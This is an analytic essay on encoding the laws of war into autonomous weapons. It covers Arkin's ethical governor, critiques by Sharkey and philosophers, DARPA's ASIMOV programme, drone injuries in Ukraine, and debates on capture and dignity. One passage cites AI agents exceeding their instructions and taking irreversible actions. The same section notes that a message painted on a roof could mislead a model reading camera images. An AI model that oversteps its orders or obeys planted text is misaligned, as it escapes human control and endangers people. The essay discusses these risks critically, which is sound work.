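The governor uses a preset table to determine how much civilian harm an attack on the convoy may cause. Before the mission, somebody rates the target's military importance from 1 to 5, and the table gives the harm permitted at each level. Level 1 permits none, level 2 a low amount, and levels 3 and 4 a medium amount. Level 5 permits even high civilian harm, so it sets no real limit. Schmitt later proposed preset limits of this kind, and the table can go out of date in the same way.

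To choose a weapon, the program uses figures like these, which the researchers invented for the demonstration:

| Weapon | Chance of stopping a small convoy | Radius of harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

The program starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the release point that does the least harm. It moves on to a less effective weapon only if that harm is still too great. Since the bomb passed, the program never tried the Hellfire, which might have spared the taxi. A commander would have to weigh the bomb's 90% chance of stopping the convoy and a destroyed taxi against the Hellfire's 20% chance and no civilian deaths. People could reasonably disagree about whether the duty to take feasible precautions requires giving up so much effectiveness, but in the program the answer is determined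 by the order in which it tries the weapons.

### Restricting weapons after harm

Another component, the ethical adaptor, takes weapons away from a robot that does more harm than it predicted. After each strike, the robot compares its prediction with the damage that its own sensors or people nearby report. If the damage is worse by more than a set margin, a running total goes up. Arkin and colleagues call this total "guilt", though they add that the robot feels nothing. The increase is

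guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*).

Here *β* is a weighted sum of several kinds of harm, and *θ* is a threshold set for each robot at the start of the mission. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the mission gets more important, so a robot on a more important mission can do more unexpected damage before it loses its weapons.

In the worked example, a robotic helicopter drops a guided bomb, expecting no civilian casualties or serious damage to buildings. Ground troops then discover that it has killed two civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. With *a* at 0.75 and *θ* left out, the sum is

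0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

The 2 stands for the two deaths, the 50 for civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and the 25 for excess damage to the building. Friendly casualties have an infinite weight, so a single one would disable every weapon at once. The most destructive weapons have the lowest thresholds, so the robot loses them first. At a total of 100, it loses all its weapons until people have reviewed the mission, though it can still serve as a scout. The total never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it. A second strike with the same result would bring the total to 115.5.

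The weights are placeholders, but in the example the two deaths themselves contributed only 1.5 points, and nearly all the rest came from harm beyond the permitted level. A robot that correctly predicted a permitted number of deaths in every strike could therefore keep all its weapons. The mechanism makes sense for catching a robot whose predictions have gone wrong, but it would do little to limit the total harm.

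The adaptor also depends on someone finding the bodies. In the example, troops were nearby, but a drone out of contact might never receive a report that it had killed anyone. A drone that explodes on its target has no weapons left to take away, so an army would have to apply any restriction to the other drones of the same type.

### What the simulation did not have to perceive

In the convoy demonstration, the simulator supplied the facts that would be hardest to establish in a real war, so the software did not have to work out from a camera image that the vehicles belonged to the enemy, which building was a hospital, whether the flats were occupied or who was in the taxi. The algorithm also includes an instruction to call friendly forces to take a prisoner if a target has "surrendered or wounded", but it contains no method for recognising surrender.

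Arkin and colleagues assume that software can identify targets accurately and report how certain it is, but concede that this is beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected better sensors, faster computers and networks of shared data to solve the problem eventually. If the robot's certainty is below a set threshold, it can move to get a better look instead of firing. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of university slides about the original report, records Arkin's caveat that no such system will be perfectly ethical.

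The computer scientist Noel Sharkey thought the assumption left very little of the problem solved. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he calls the governor a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems nobody had yet developed. On its own, it could not distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". He also doubts that programmers could define a civilian in code, because the 1977 treaty defines civilians only as people who are not combatants.

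Sharkey distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aiming point that do the least harm, and software can help with that. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, for example when a better choice of bomb would reduce the number of children killed in an attack near a school from 200 to 50. The governor searches for the least harmful option, but it takes the answer to whether the attack is acceptable from its table.

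This criticism is mostly right, though Sharkey goes too far in saying that the governor has no inference engine. The prototype had a program that tested logical statements against the constraints, but it had no way to check whether the statements were true. Recognition software has improved a great deal since 2012, which narrows this gap for tanks and people in clear view, but the governor would still need information about who has surrendered and who lives in the flats.

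Sharkey also objects to the software's terminology. He borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for names that describe what programmers hope a program does rather than what it does. In Sharkey's view, words such as "guilt" and "compassion" imply human abilities that the software lacks. Disabling a weapon when a number reaches a limit is like a thermostat turning off the heating, which people don't consider ethical behavior. He suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name for the guilt function.

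Renaming the mechanism would not change how useful it is, but names can affect how officials and commanders use a machine. Calling it "guilt" rather than a "weapons disabler" may lead people to assume that the drone understands what it did, instead of asking what triggers the mechanism. Sharkey particularly worries that lawmakers and senior officers will come to believe that a technical fix for the moral problems is close.

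### Does moral judgement reduce to rules?

In another demonstration, loosely based on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. Its main software proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. That rule depended on the location and took no account of the mourning, so it would not have applied if the soldiers had buried their comrade in an open field. The law makes no exception for mourning soldiers either, but a person watching might think their mourning mattered.

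Some philosophers argue that any set of rules will have gaps like this. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce it to a list of principles, and that they can't. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that any moral code would run into cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". They also cite the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who thinks moral judgement always depends on the particular case.

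Suppose, for example, that a machine-gun crew beside a chapel is firing on fleeing families. Under the rule about cultural landmarks, the drone would have to hold fire. A programmer could add an exception for enemies who are shooting at civilians, but the chapel might be full of people sheltering, so that exception would need its own exception. Purves and colleagues argue that the list would never be complete and that the machine lacks the ability to know when to add to it. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, reaches the related conclusion that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them.

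Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), an essay by the legal scholar John Danaher, offers two replies. One is that programmers don't have to write down every principle, because a machine could infer its own from a large set of examples. The other is that a machine without moral judgement might still make fewer mistakes than a soldier. Danaher imagines a soldier who knows whom it is right to attack but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because of slowness and errors in the field, while a weapon with no moral understanding does so 5% of the time. It is hard to insist on using the soldier when that would mean four times as many wrongful deaths.

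Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer factual mistakes than people and carry out decisions more reliably, but argue that people who kill in war should also act for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do. They think this always counts against using such a weapon but does not justify an absolute ban, because a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2016) questions whether soldiers are so different from machines. MacIntosh points out that much of legal and moral life consists of people trying to discipline themselves to follow rules. Legislators make laws, judges interpret them, and police officers make arrests without having to decide what the law should be. A private soldier doesn't need to be a perfect moral judge, so a machine in a similar role wouldn't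 need to be one either. People can also write a machine's rules at leisure, with colleagues and critics checking them, whereas a soldier may have to apply rules while tired or frightened.

MacIntosh thinks the higher functions of law are easier to automate than perception. A program can suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms more easily than it can detect that a patient is in pain. This view supports the idea of a governor, but it also supports Sharkey's criticism, because it implies that Arkin's team automated the easier part.

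MacIntosh also admits that the argument may depend on what law is. A machine could follow law that consists of clear rules applied literally, but much less of the law can go into code if it is a continuing argument about what ambiguous rules mean. The law of armed conflict contains both kinds of rule. "Do not attack a hospital on this list" is close to a rule that a clerk could apply, but someone has to interpret "excessive", "feasible" and "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" in each case. The objection from Purves and colleagues is therefore strong against a weapon that has to apply the whole law, and weaker against one that people use only where the clear rules are enough.

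### Protected emblems and no-strike lists

The least ambitious way to write the laws of war into a weapon's software is to code only their clearest prohibitions. A weapon could compare its aiming point with the coordinates on a no-strike list and call off the attack if any were within a set distance. It could also search its camera image for a red cross or red crescent, the emblems that mark medical units, and break off if it found one. These checks can only stop an attack, so people still have to decide which targets the weapon may strike.

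This makes mistakes less harmful. If the software detects a red cross that isn't there, the user loses one target. If it misses a real one, the ambulance is in no more danger than it would have been without the check, provided that users don't become less careful because they trust the software. If weapons would otherwise strike ten marked ambulances by mistake, and the software recognises the emblem on eight of them, eight crews survive, even though that recognition rate would be far too low for choosing whom to kill.

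In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the US military's investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. A fire-control computer that blocked firing until someone had loaded the current list might have prevented the attack. A computer with an old list, or with the wrong position because of jamming, might still have allowed it.

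Most people whom the law protects, such as a family in a flat or a surrendering soldier, have no emblem and are on no list. An enemy can also illegally paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry, or illegally launch attacks from a hospital, which can then lose its protection, normally after a warning. A fixed rule would still protect both the lorry and the hospital. An army could accept this because it could still send a weapon under human control if the target was important enough.

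### Learning from examples

If a machine could learn from examples, as Danaher suggests, developers would not have to write out every exception. They might train a system on thousands of real and invented attacks that military lawyers had labelled lawful or unlawful, so that it could predict the label for a new case. It might then distinguish the machine-gun crew beside an empty chapel from the one beside a chapel full of people, without anyone having coded the difference.

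The labels would reflect the lawyers' disagreements about proportionality, so the system would learn one side's view, or an average that neither side had endorsed. The training data would contain few examples of rare events, such as a clear surrender to a drone, though these may matter most. If most of the unlawful examples happened to be in towns, the system might also wrongly learn to hold fire near buildings and attack too readily in the countryside, even during a village market.

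It would also be harder to find out why such a system had fired. Arkin's governor reports the constraint that blocked an attack, and an investigator can read that constraint and check it for programming mistakes. A learned model usually outputs only a score. An army could combine the two, using a learned model to recognise people and objects and fixed rules to determine what the weapon may do. But the rules would not catch an error in recognition, an objection Sharkey also made to the governor.

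### Language models and orders in code

Large language models could in principle read the rules of engagement as people write them, so nobody would have to translate each paragraph into logic. A model could also consider an exception that the drafters had left unstated. But it might answer the same question differently when the question was reworded, and it could misread an order while explaining its decision fluently. If it also processed camera images, an enemy might paint a message on a roof to mislead it.

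In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and thought they might one day prove critical to national defence. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that month, listed directing autonomous weapons among the uses of its models it would not allow. The contract wording it published was narrower, and applied the restriction only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

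Amodei's statement deserves some weight because a company that sells AI models has a commercial reason to call them reliable. But it is a general judgement about the models of early 2026 and gives no error rate for recognising surrender or applying an order. Newer models could be reliable enough for some tasks and not for others.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a check that does not rely on the AI system's reading of its orders. They cite incidents in which AI agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions. Their design would register each system to a responsible person or organisation and bind it to orders that software can execute. A planner would write a military mission plan in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with fixed rules, each stating what the system may or must not do under a given condition. A legal officer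 would review the plan, and it would take effect when the approving officer signed it.

In their fictional example, an unarmed search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where it is likely to lose contact with its base. A chip on board checks each manoeuvre against the plan and blocks any that fall outside it, with or without a radio link. The drone's authority to act ends at limits the planner set beforehand. For more serious actions, the plan could require separate approval from several officers.

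Blycha and colleagues in effect propose a governor with a chain of signatures. The rules again sit between the decision and the action, but there is also a record of who wrote them, who approved them and what the system did. This record would help an investigator after a wrongful strike, and a chip that the main software cannot overrule is a useful safeguard. The design does not solve the perception problem. The system would refuse intelligence data that someone had tampered with, but it would accept a genuine report that gives the wrong house. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and lists testing the design in practice among its open questions.

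### Measuring whether a weapon follows the rules

Whichever method developers choose, an army needs to know how well the result works. In January 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, called for proposals on this with its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is, and how ready an autonomous system is to handle a situation of that difficulty. It does not build weapons or write software to control them. It has two phases and lasts 24 months, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

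DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. The recipients, which include Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales, are developing software that generates many variations of a scenario and makes them progressively harder. A series might begin with a tank alone in a desert, then add a village, and then have the crew climb out with their hands up. Keller compares the intended scale to Technology Readiness Levels, which engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how close a technology is to practical use.

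The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." One difficulty is that testers would have to agree on the right answer to an ethical scenario before they could mark a machine wrong, and experienced people disagree about the hard cases of proportionality. A radio's readiness level, by contrast, depends on whether the radio works, which engineers can agree on.

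DARPA also treats following the commander's intent as a key part of the programme. That fits the first half of Payne's rule, but the benchmark would also need scenarios where the commander orders an attack on prisoners and the right response is to refuse. Arkin's governor would pass such a test if the simulator labelled the people as prisoners.

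## What would it mean for a machine to kill humanely?

Payne's first rule says that a weapon should choose the right target and kill that target "as humanely as possible". People use "humane" in two senses. In the bodily sense, a killing is humane if it causes no more pain and injury than it has to. In the moral sense, it is humane if it treats the person killed as a human being. A well-run slaughterhouse kills humanely only in the bodily sense, and few people would think that standard good enough for killing a soldier.

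The law of armed conflict has dealt with bodily suffering since the 1860s. It covers the moral sense of "humane" much less, although much of the opposition to autonomous weapons is based on that sense.

### From exploding bullets to Article 35

In 1863, the Russian army introduced a bullet that exploded when it hit a hard surface. A version from 1867 also exploded in soft material, including the human body. The Tsar thought this so dangerous to troops that he invited other states to discuss it. *New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002) describes the resulting St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as the forerunner of later arms control treaties.

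The declaration starts from the premise that the only legitimate aim of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to do this. In the text published by the ICRC, weapons go beyond that aim if they "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable". The states also gave up explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Armies now fire explosive grenades lighter than that, but the reasoning behind the limit is still part of the law.

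The declaration counts certain death against a weapon, because a wounded soldier is already out of the fight and might recover. This fits awkwardly with one natural reading of Payne's rule, that killing humanely means killing instantly and with certainty. A drone that instantly killed everyone it hit would spare them pain but also take away their chance of surviving.

In English translation, the general ban in the Hague Regulations of 1907 covered arms "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", which made the designer's intention seem decisive. The French original covered arms liable to cause such suffering. Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I is closer to the French, as McClelland notes in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol* (2003). It prohibits weapons and methods of warfare that by their nature cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering".

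The International Court of Justice described unnecessary suffering in 1996 as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". Whether suffering is unnecessary therefore depends on how much harm the objective requires. A bullet that shatters a thigh bone can be lawful, because it is hard to stop an armed soldier with much less harm. Poison on the same bullet would add pain without stopping the soldier any sooner.

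### The attempt to define suffering by wounds

Such comparisons leave a lot to opinion. In 1996, an ICRC symposium on medicine and weapons concluded that someone should define the banned effects objectively. The SIrUS Project, short for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", tried to write such a definition using medical records. Its experts, most of them health professionals, combined 50 years of published military data with the ICRC's own records of 26,636 weapon injuries. They looked at how many people died, how large the wounds were, and how many operations and blood transfusions the survivors needed.

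Ordinary bullets, bombs and shells had fairly consistent effects. No more than 22% of the people they hit died before reaching hospital, and no more than 5% of those who reached hospital died of their injuries. Fewer than 10% of the survivors who reached hospital had wounds of the largest grade. By contrast, survivors of anti-personnel mines that explode underfoot needed on average twice as many operations as people injured by other weapons, and four times as many transfusions.

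From this baseline, the project proposed four criteria, which McClelland lists. A weapon would count as causing superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering if its design led to any of the following:

- a specific disease, abnormal physical or psychological state, permanent disability or disfigurement
- the death of more than 25% of casualties in the field, or more than 5% in hospital
- wounds of grade 3, the largest in the Red Cross classification
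- effects for which doctors have no well-recognised and proven treatment.

The World Medical Association endorsed the criteria in 1998. At a meeting in Switzerland in January 2001, however, government experts criticised the wound classification and, more seriously, the absence of military necessity. McClelland, a British Army lawyer who reviewed new weapons, wrote that the project provided "only half the equation". Whether an injury is superfluous depends on what the military purpose required, which a wound chart does not show. Daoust and colleagues record that the meeting did not broadly accept the proposals.

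The objection holds against the four criteria on their own, but less so against the version that the ICRC put to governments in 1999, which used the medical effects as a warning sign. If a weapon would cause one of these effects by design, the state would weigh its military usefulness against that effect and ask whether another lawful weapon could do the same job without it. This largely brings back the question of military usefulness, which the four criteria leave out. Governments did accept that lawyers should look at medical evidence when they review a weapon, and the ICRC later wrote a guide to such reviews.

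### What autonomy changes

SIrUS and Article 35 both concern what a weapon does to a body. The same fragmentation charge causes the same wounds whether it is fitted to a piloted drone or an autonomous one. The ICRC accordingly treats autonomous weapons like any others on this point. The law prohibits an autonomous weapon that is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering or is designed to blind people permanently, but selecting targets without a person does not by itself break the rule. Autonomy also does not make a weapon with a lawful charge more humane.

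GIGA (2026), a German research institute, argues that the conflict is deeper because autonomous weapons select targets without moral reasoning and so cannot weigh suffering against military necessity. But a rifle can't do that either. The ban leaves the weighing to the states and people who choose the weapon, and they can do it before the weapon is switched on. GIGA's point would matter more for a robot that carried several munitions and chose among them, since it might use an incendiary charge on someone when a bullet would have been enough. An army could avoid this problem by not equipping the robot with incendiary charges.

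Software could still affect suffering by controlling where a weapon hits. The SIrUS experts excluded from their baseline any weapon designed to strike a particular part of the body, as a mine strikes the foot. If developers trained a drone to steer at the face, its wounds would be equally predictable. The aiming software would be as much a part of the design as the explosive, so a lawyer who examined only the warhead would miss that the drone was designed to hit the face.

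### Wounds from small drones in Ukraine

The small explosive drones used in Ukraine best indicate what a cheap autonomous weapon would do to the people it hit. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, but an autonomous drone could carry the same charge. Drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to a French research institute cited in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026).

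Russian military doctors reached a similar figure by questioning about 6,000 wounded soldiers. In periods without major assaults, drones caused more than 75% of the injuries, artillery 20% and small arms 4%, according to IStories' *Three Quarters of Russian Military Injuries in Positional Warfare Are From UAVs* (2025).

It is harder to find out how often the drones kill. Shertz's *FPV Drone Casualties in Ukraine* cites figures that Ukrainian military medics posted for January to September 2024. The killed-in-action rate for FPV attacks was only 3.6%, but these attacks accounted for 26.3% of all combat deaths in the medics' data. Both figures can be right if the drones hit many people. For example, if drones caused half of all casualties, other weapons would have killed about 10% of the people they hit.

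Of the FPV casualties who arrived alive, 22% had head or neck injuries, 19% leg injuries, 14% arm injuries and 8% burns. Another 19% had only ear injuries. *Medicine in the drone age*, by Spilsbury, Miles and colleagues, also reports more head, neck and acoustic injuries. Shertz, an emergency physician and former army medic, is less sure that this is new, since 25% of soldiers wounded in the Second World War had head or neck wounds, as did 15% of those wounded in Vietnam.

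The medics also recorded toxic exposure in 3.4% of the drone casualties, and generally attributed it to chloropicrin from Russian grenades. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans using this choking agent in war, whether a person or software chooses the target.

Other evidence points to worse injuries. The systematic review *Pattern of blast injuries* cites a 2025 study by Lawry that found more extensive wounds among Ukrainian soldiers than earlier studies found in Iraq and Afghanistan. Ukraine's chief military surgeon, Kostiantyn Humeniuk, said that fewer of the wounded now return to duty and that isolated minor wounds are becoming rarer, according to Ukrinform's *Fewer wounded soldiers returning to duty due to FPV drone injuries*.

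The death rate of 3.6% is probably also too low. The medics did not say how they had collected their data, and a soldier who dies in a forward trench may never appear in a hospital's records. A battalion's chief medical officer told The Kyiv Independent (*In Ukraine's drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*, 2026) that most soldiers who reach his first treatment point have light injuries, because the critically wounded often die before anyone can fetch them. Vehicles may be unable to get within 10 to 20 kilometres of the most forward positions. One medic estimated that 80% of the people whom timely evacuation might have saved had died at the front.

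The Russian doctors found that the time to surgery had tripled, to 14.5 hours. The chief doctor of a Ukrainian military hospital in Kharkiv told Reuters that evacuation took more than three days on average. One of the hospital's patients had worn a tourniquet for more than two months.

These delays expose a weakness in the SIrUS threshold for deaths. Among American troops, the share of casualties who died fell from 36% in Vietnam to 10% in Iraq and Afghanistan, although bullets had not become less harmful. The War Horse attributes the drop partly to rapid evacuation and surgery. Deaths from the same drone charge might stay under the 25% limit where ambulances can drive and exceed it where they can't.

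An army's actions after the explosion may therefore affect suffering more than the size of the charge does. The medic quoted by The Kyiv Independent said that Russian troops send a swarm of drones as soon as they hear the word "evacuation" on the radio. The First Geneva Convention prohibits attacks on the wounded and requires both sides to take all possible measures to collect them.

Autonomous weapons could make rescue harder still. Ukraine uses ground robots to carry supplies and bring back the wounded, and they completed more than 7,000 missions in January 2026. A target profile based on the shape of such a robot would match it whether it was loaded with ammunition or had a wounded soldier strapped on top.

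### Small warheads and quick deaths

A smaller warhead puts fewer bystanders at risk, but it is also less likely to kill its target outright. If a soldier is standing 15 metres from a family, and a drone's charge kills within 3 metres and wounds within 10, the family is safe. The soldier dies immediately if the drone explodes right beside them. If it explodes 5 metres away, the soldier may be left with fragments in the abdomen, where a tourniquet is no use, and take hours to die. A charge with three times the reach would kill the soldier at 5 metres, but it would also wound the family.

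The law favours the family, because the rules on proportionality and precautions in attack protect civilians, while Article 35 protects the soldier only from injury beyond what the military purpose requires. The soldier's slower death would be hard to call unnecessary when it resulted from an effort to keep the blast away from children.

Better aim eases the conflict between killing quickly and sparing people nearby, because a small charge that explodes against the body can do both. Good guidance software could therefore make a weapon more humane, but it can't guarantee that result. Andriy Meskov, a Ukrainian drone pilot, told Reuters that an FPV drone followed him and two comrades into a building, bounced off his helmet and exploded next to his leg, shattering the knee.

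If a strike leaves a soldier alive but too badly hurt to fight, the user can't lawfully send a second drone to end the soldier's pain. The soldier is now hors de combat, and a mercy killing is still an attack on a protected person. An autonomous weapon therefore has one chance to kill quickly, and if it fails, the humane course is to let medics through.

Small warheads also do little to protect civilians whom users target. UN monitors counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. About 13% of these casualties died. The monitors documented operators deliberately attacking people who were driving, cycling or walking. Even careful users may endanger civilians by sending a small drone into a street where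 they would never have fired artillery.

### Should a machine try to capture first?

A soldier who meets an armed enemy at close range often has to shoot at once or risk being shot. A robot runs no such personal risk, which raises the question of whether its user should have to try something less than killing.

In 2009 the ICRC issued guidance on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. Under its ninth recommendation, even against people who may lawfully be targeted, the kind and degree of force must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. The guidance draws on a maxim of the ICRC jurist Jean Pictet, who thought that soldiers should capture an enemy rather than wound him, and wound him rather than kill him, if the military result would be the same. According to the guidance, this limit would rarely restrain anyone in a large battle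 between armies, but it has more practical effect where a force already controls the area, as in an occupied town.

The guidance does not bind states, and this recommendation was its most disputed part. W. Hays Parks, a longtime lawyer for the US Department of Defense, argued in 2010 that the ICRC had neither the mandate nor the expertise to make the recommendation and had got the law wrong.

Two law professors took up the argument in the *European Journal of International Law* in 2013. One of them, Ryan Goodman, defended a limited duty to capture, based partly on the drafting history of the ban on unnecessary suffering. He reasoned that if killing an enemy gains nothing that capture would not, the death is superfluous injury. The duty doesn't require soldiers to accept extra risk to themselves or give up a military advantage.

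Michael Schmitt, who also proposed preset casualty limits for autonomous weapons, replied that states had never accepted such a duty. In his view, an attacker may kill enemy combatants at any time until they are hors de combat, even if they are asleep or fleeing. Schmitt agreed that some of the killings Goodman had in mind would be illegal, but he argued that this was because a person completely at the attacker's mercy is already in the enemy's power and therefore hors de combat.

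With human soldiers, the two positions rarely lead to different results, because almost any attempt at capture is dangerous. With robots, the results would differ more often. Suppose a lone sentry is asleep at a bridge, with friendly infantry ten minutes away. A patrol that crept up to seize the sentry might be shot, so even Goodman would let it fire from a distance. If the patrol had an armed ground robot with a loudspeaker, it could send the robot to order the sentry to lie down. The soldiers would face much less risk, so Goodman's duty might apply. Schmitt's reading would still permit the robot to fire without warning.

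Even on Goodman's view, the duty often wouldn't apply. A shouted warning gives up surprise, and the sentry might wake a whole company. If the only robot in the sector is lost, the next patrol goes out without one, which puts soldiers at risk again. A small explosive drone can't capture anyone. Its user might have a duty to hold it back if a robot that could capture people were nearby, but an army that had bought only explosive drones would have nothing else to send.

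Shooting to wound first is not clearly humane, even though a machine might aim at a leg more steadily than a frightened soldier could. A bullet through the thigh can cut the main artery, and the victim may bleed to death within minutes. Where evacuation takes three days, a shot meant to spare someone's life could easily lead to a slower death. Warning and capture are more clearly humane, provided somebody can collect the prisoner.

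Payne's rule is stricter than Schmitt's reading of the law. A user who wants to kill "as humanely as possible" has a reason to warn first whenever a warning has few drawbacks, even if no treaty requires it. An army could write such warnings into its rules of engagement for particular jobs, such as using a robot to cover the only exit from a surrounded bunker, without waiting for lawyers to agree on what the law requires.

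### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

A weapon could meet every requirement about wounds and warnings and still be inhumane in the moral sense. In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they "lack morality and mortality". He objected that delegating the decision removes the moment in which a human might deliberate. In later work, he framed the objection in terms of dignity, arguing that the weapon treats a person as a set of data to match and that the person cannot appeal to the humanity of whoever is deciding.

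The philosopher Peter Asaro had made a related argument in 2012 by comparing killing in war with sentencing in court. Most people would object to a machine that sentenced defendants to death, even an accurate one, because defendants are entitled to have a human consider their case. Asaro thinks that killing in war is also arbitrary unless a person has considered the decision, and that people therefore have a duty not to hand that decision to a machine.

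Gubrud (2012), in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, is more concerned with what automation would do to the people on whose behalf the machine kills. Gubrud, a physicist and early campaigner against autonomous weapons, concedes that machines might sometimes tell fighters from civilians as well as people do, and argues that fears about their mistakes would justify regulation but not a complete ban. Gubrud bases the case for a ban on a new principle, that killing must remain a human act for which someone takes responsibility. A community that kills feels the burden and can eventually say "Enough", while machines could carry on a conflict that no longer meant anything to anyone. Gubrud does not claim to prove this principle from existing law or philosophy, and would make an exception for guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

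The one place in the law where such arguments might fit is the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. It says that where no treaty or custom applies, people remain protected by the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Daoust and colleagues think the clause arguably prohibits weapons abhorrent to the public conscience, but states have not agreed that it can ban a weapon by itself. The ICRC left both ethics and the clause out of its 2025 legal paper, but warned in March 2026 that using autonomous weapons risks undermining these same principles unless states set clear limits.

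The usual reply to the dignity argument is that other ways of killing in war are no more respectful. In 2016, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher questioned whether autonomous weapons threaten their victims' dignity any more than these do. A gun crew that shells a map reference never sees the people there and could not hear an appeal from them. A frightened soldier who shoots at a shape in a doorway may not be thinking about that person's worth. If dignity required the killer to consider each victim as an individual, most deaths in modern war would violate it.

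Defenders of the dignity argument can accept this and condemn artillery too, but then they are objecting to most of modern warfare, and autonomy is only a small part of their complaint. Or they can look for a difference between artillery and autonomous weapons. The most promising one is that somebody decided to shell those people, in that place, at that time, while the user of an autonomous weapon may have decided only that people of a certain description may die at some point.

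This difference is real, but it comes in degrees. It almost disappears when ten drones hit a trench together, but it is large when a drone hunts through a district for a month, because nobody has made a decision about any of the people it will find. The dignity argument is therefore much more convincing as an objection to long searches for people than as an objection to all weapons that select their own targets.

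Asaro also has to explain why the comparison with a court holds in war. Defendants get a hearing because the court must find out what they did, whereas the law lets soldiers kill enemy combatants for belonging to the other side. And if machines did make fewer mistakes, as in Danaher's invented comparison, supporters of a ban would have to say how much dignity matters compared with the lives of the extra people soldiers would kill by mistake.

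Those who reject the dignity argument because a bomb is just as impersonal must explain what makes the bomb acceptable and show that the autonomous weapon shares that feature. The comparison alone proves only that the two are equally good or equally bad. If a bombing is acceptable because a person looked at the evidence and chose whom to attack, the user of an autonomous weapon must know enough about its future victims to have chosen them in the same sense. A commander who releases a drone to look for "armed persons" over the next month knows almost nothing about who they will be.

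## Should a machine be held to the standard of a human soldier?

John Danaher used invented error rates to compare a soldier with a more accurate machine. Nobody has measured the real rates in a war, but researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on how soldiers treat civilians and why they shoot the wrong people.

### What American troops in Iraq reported

In 2006 a US Army team surveyed the mental health of troops in Iraq, and for the first time included questions about ethics. The fieldwork ran from 28 August to 3 October, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, as reported by Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. The advocacy group Human Rights First listed some of the answers:

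| View | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture is acceptable to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| I would risk my own safety for a non-combatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
| I would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

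*Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Sara Wood, 2007) reports that about 10% of the troops surveyed admitted mistreating non-combatants, by stealing from them or by unnecessarily damaging their property, hitting them or kicking them. Soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Major General Gale Pollock, the army's acting surgeon general, said that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, and credited their leaders. Her claim may be true of torture, which she mentioned, but it is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreatment.

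Troops were reporting on themselves, so the real figure may be higher. The published results also disagree. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts property damage alone at 13% of the soldiers, and willingness to report a killing at 44% rather than 55%. More importantly, none of these questions measured how often troops had shot the wrong person. Someone who smashes a family's door for no reason might still be careful about when to fire.

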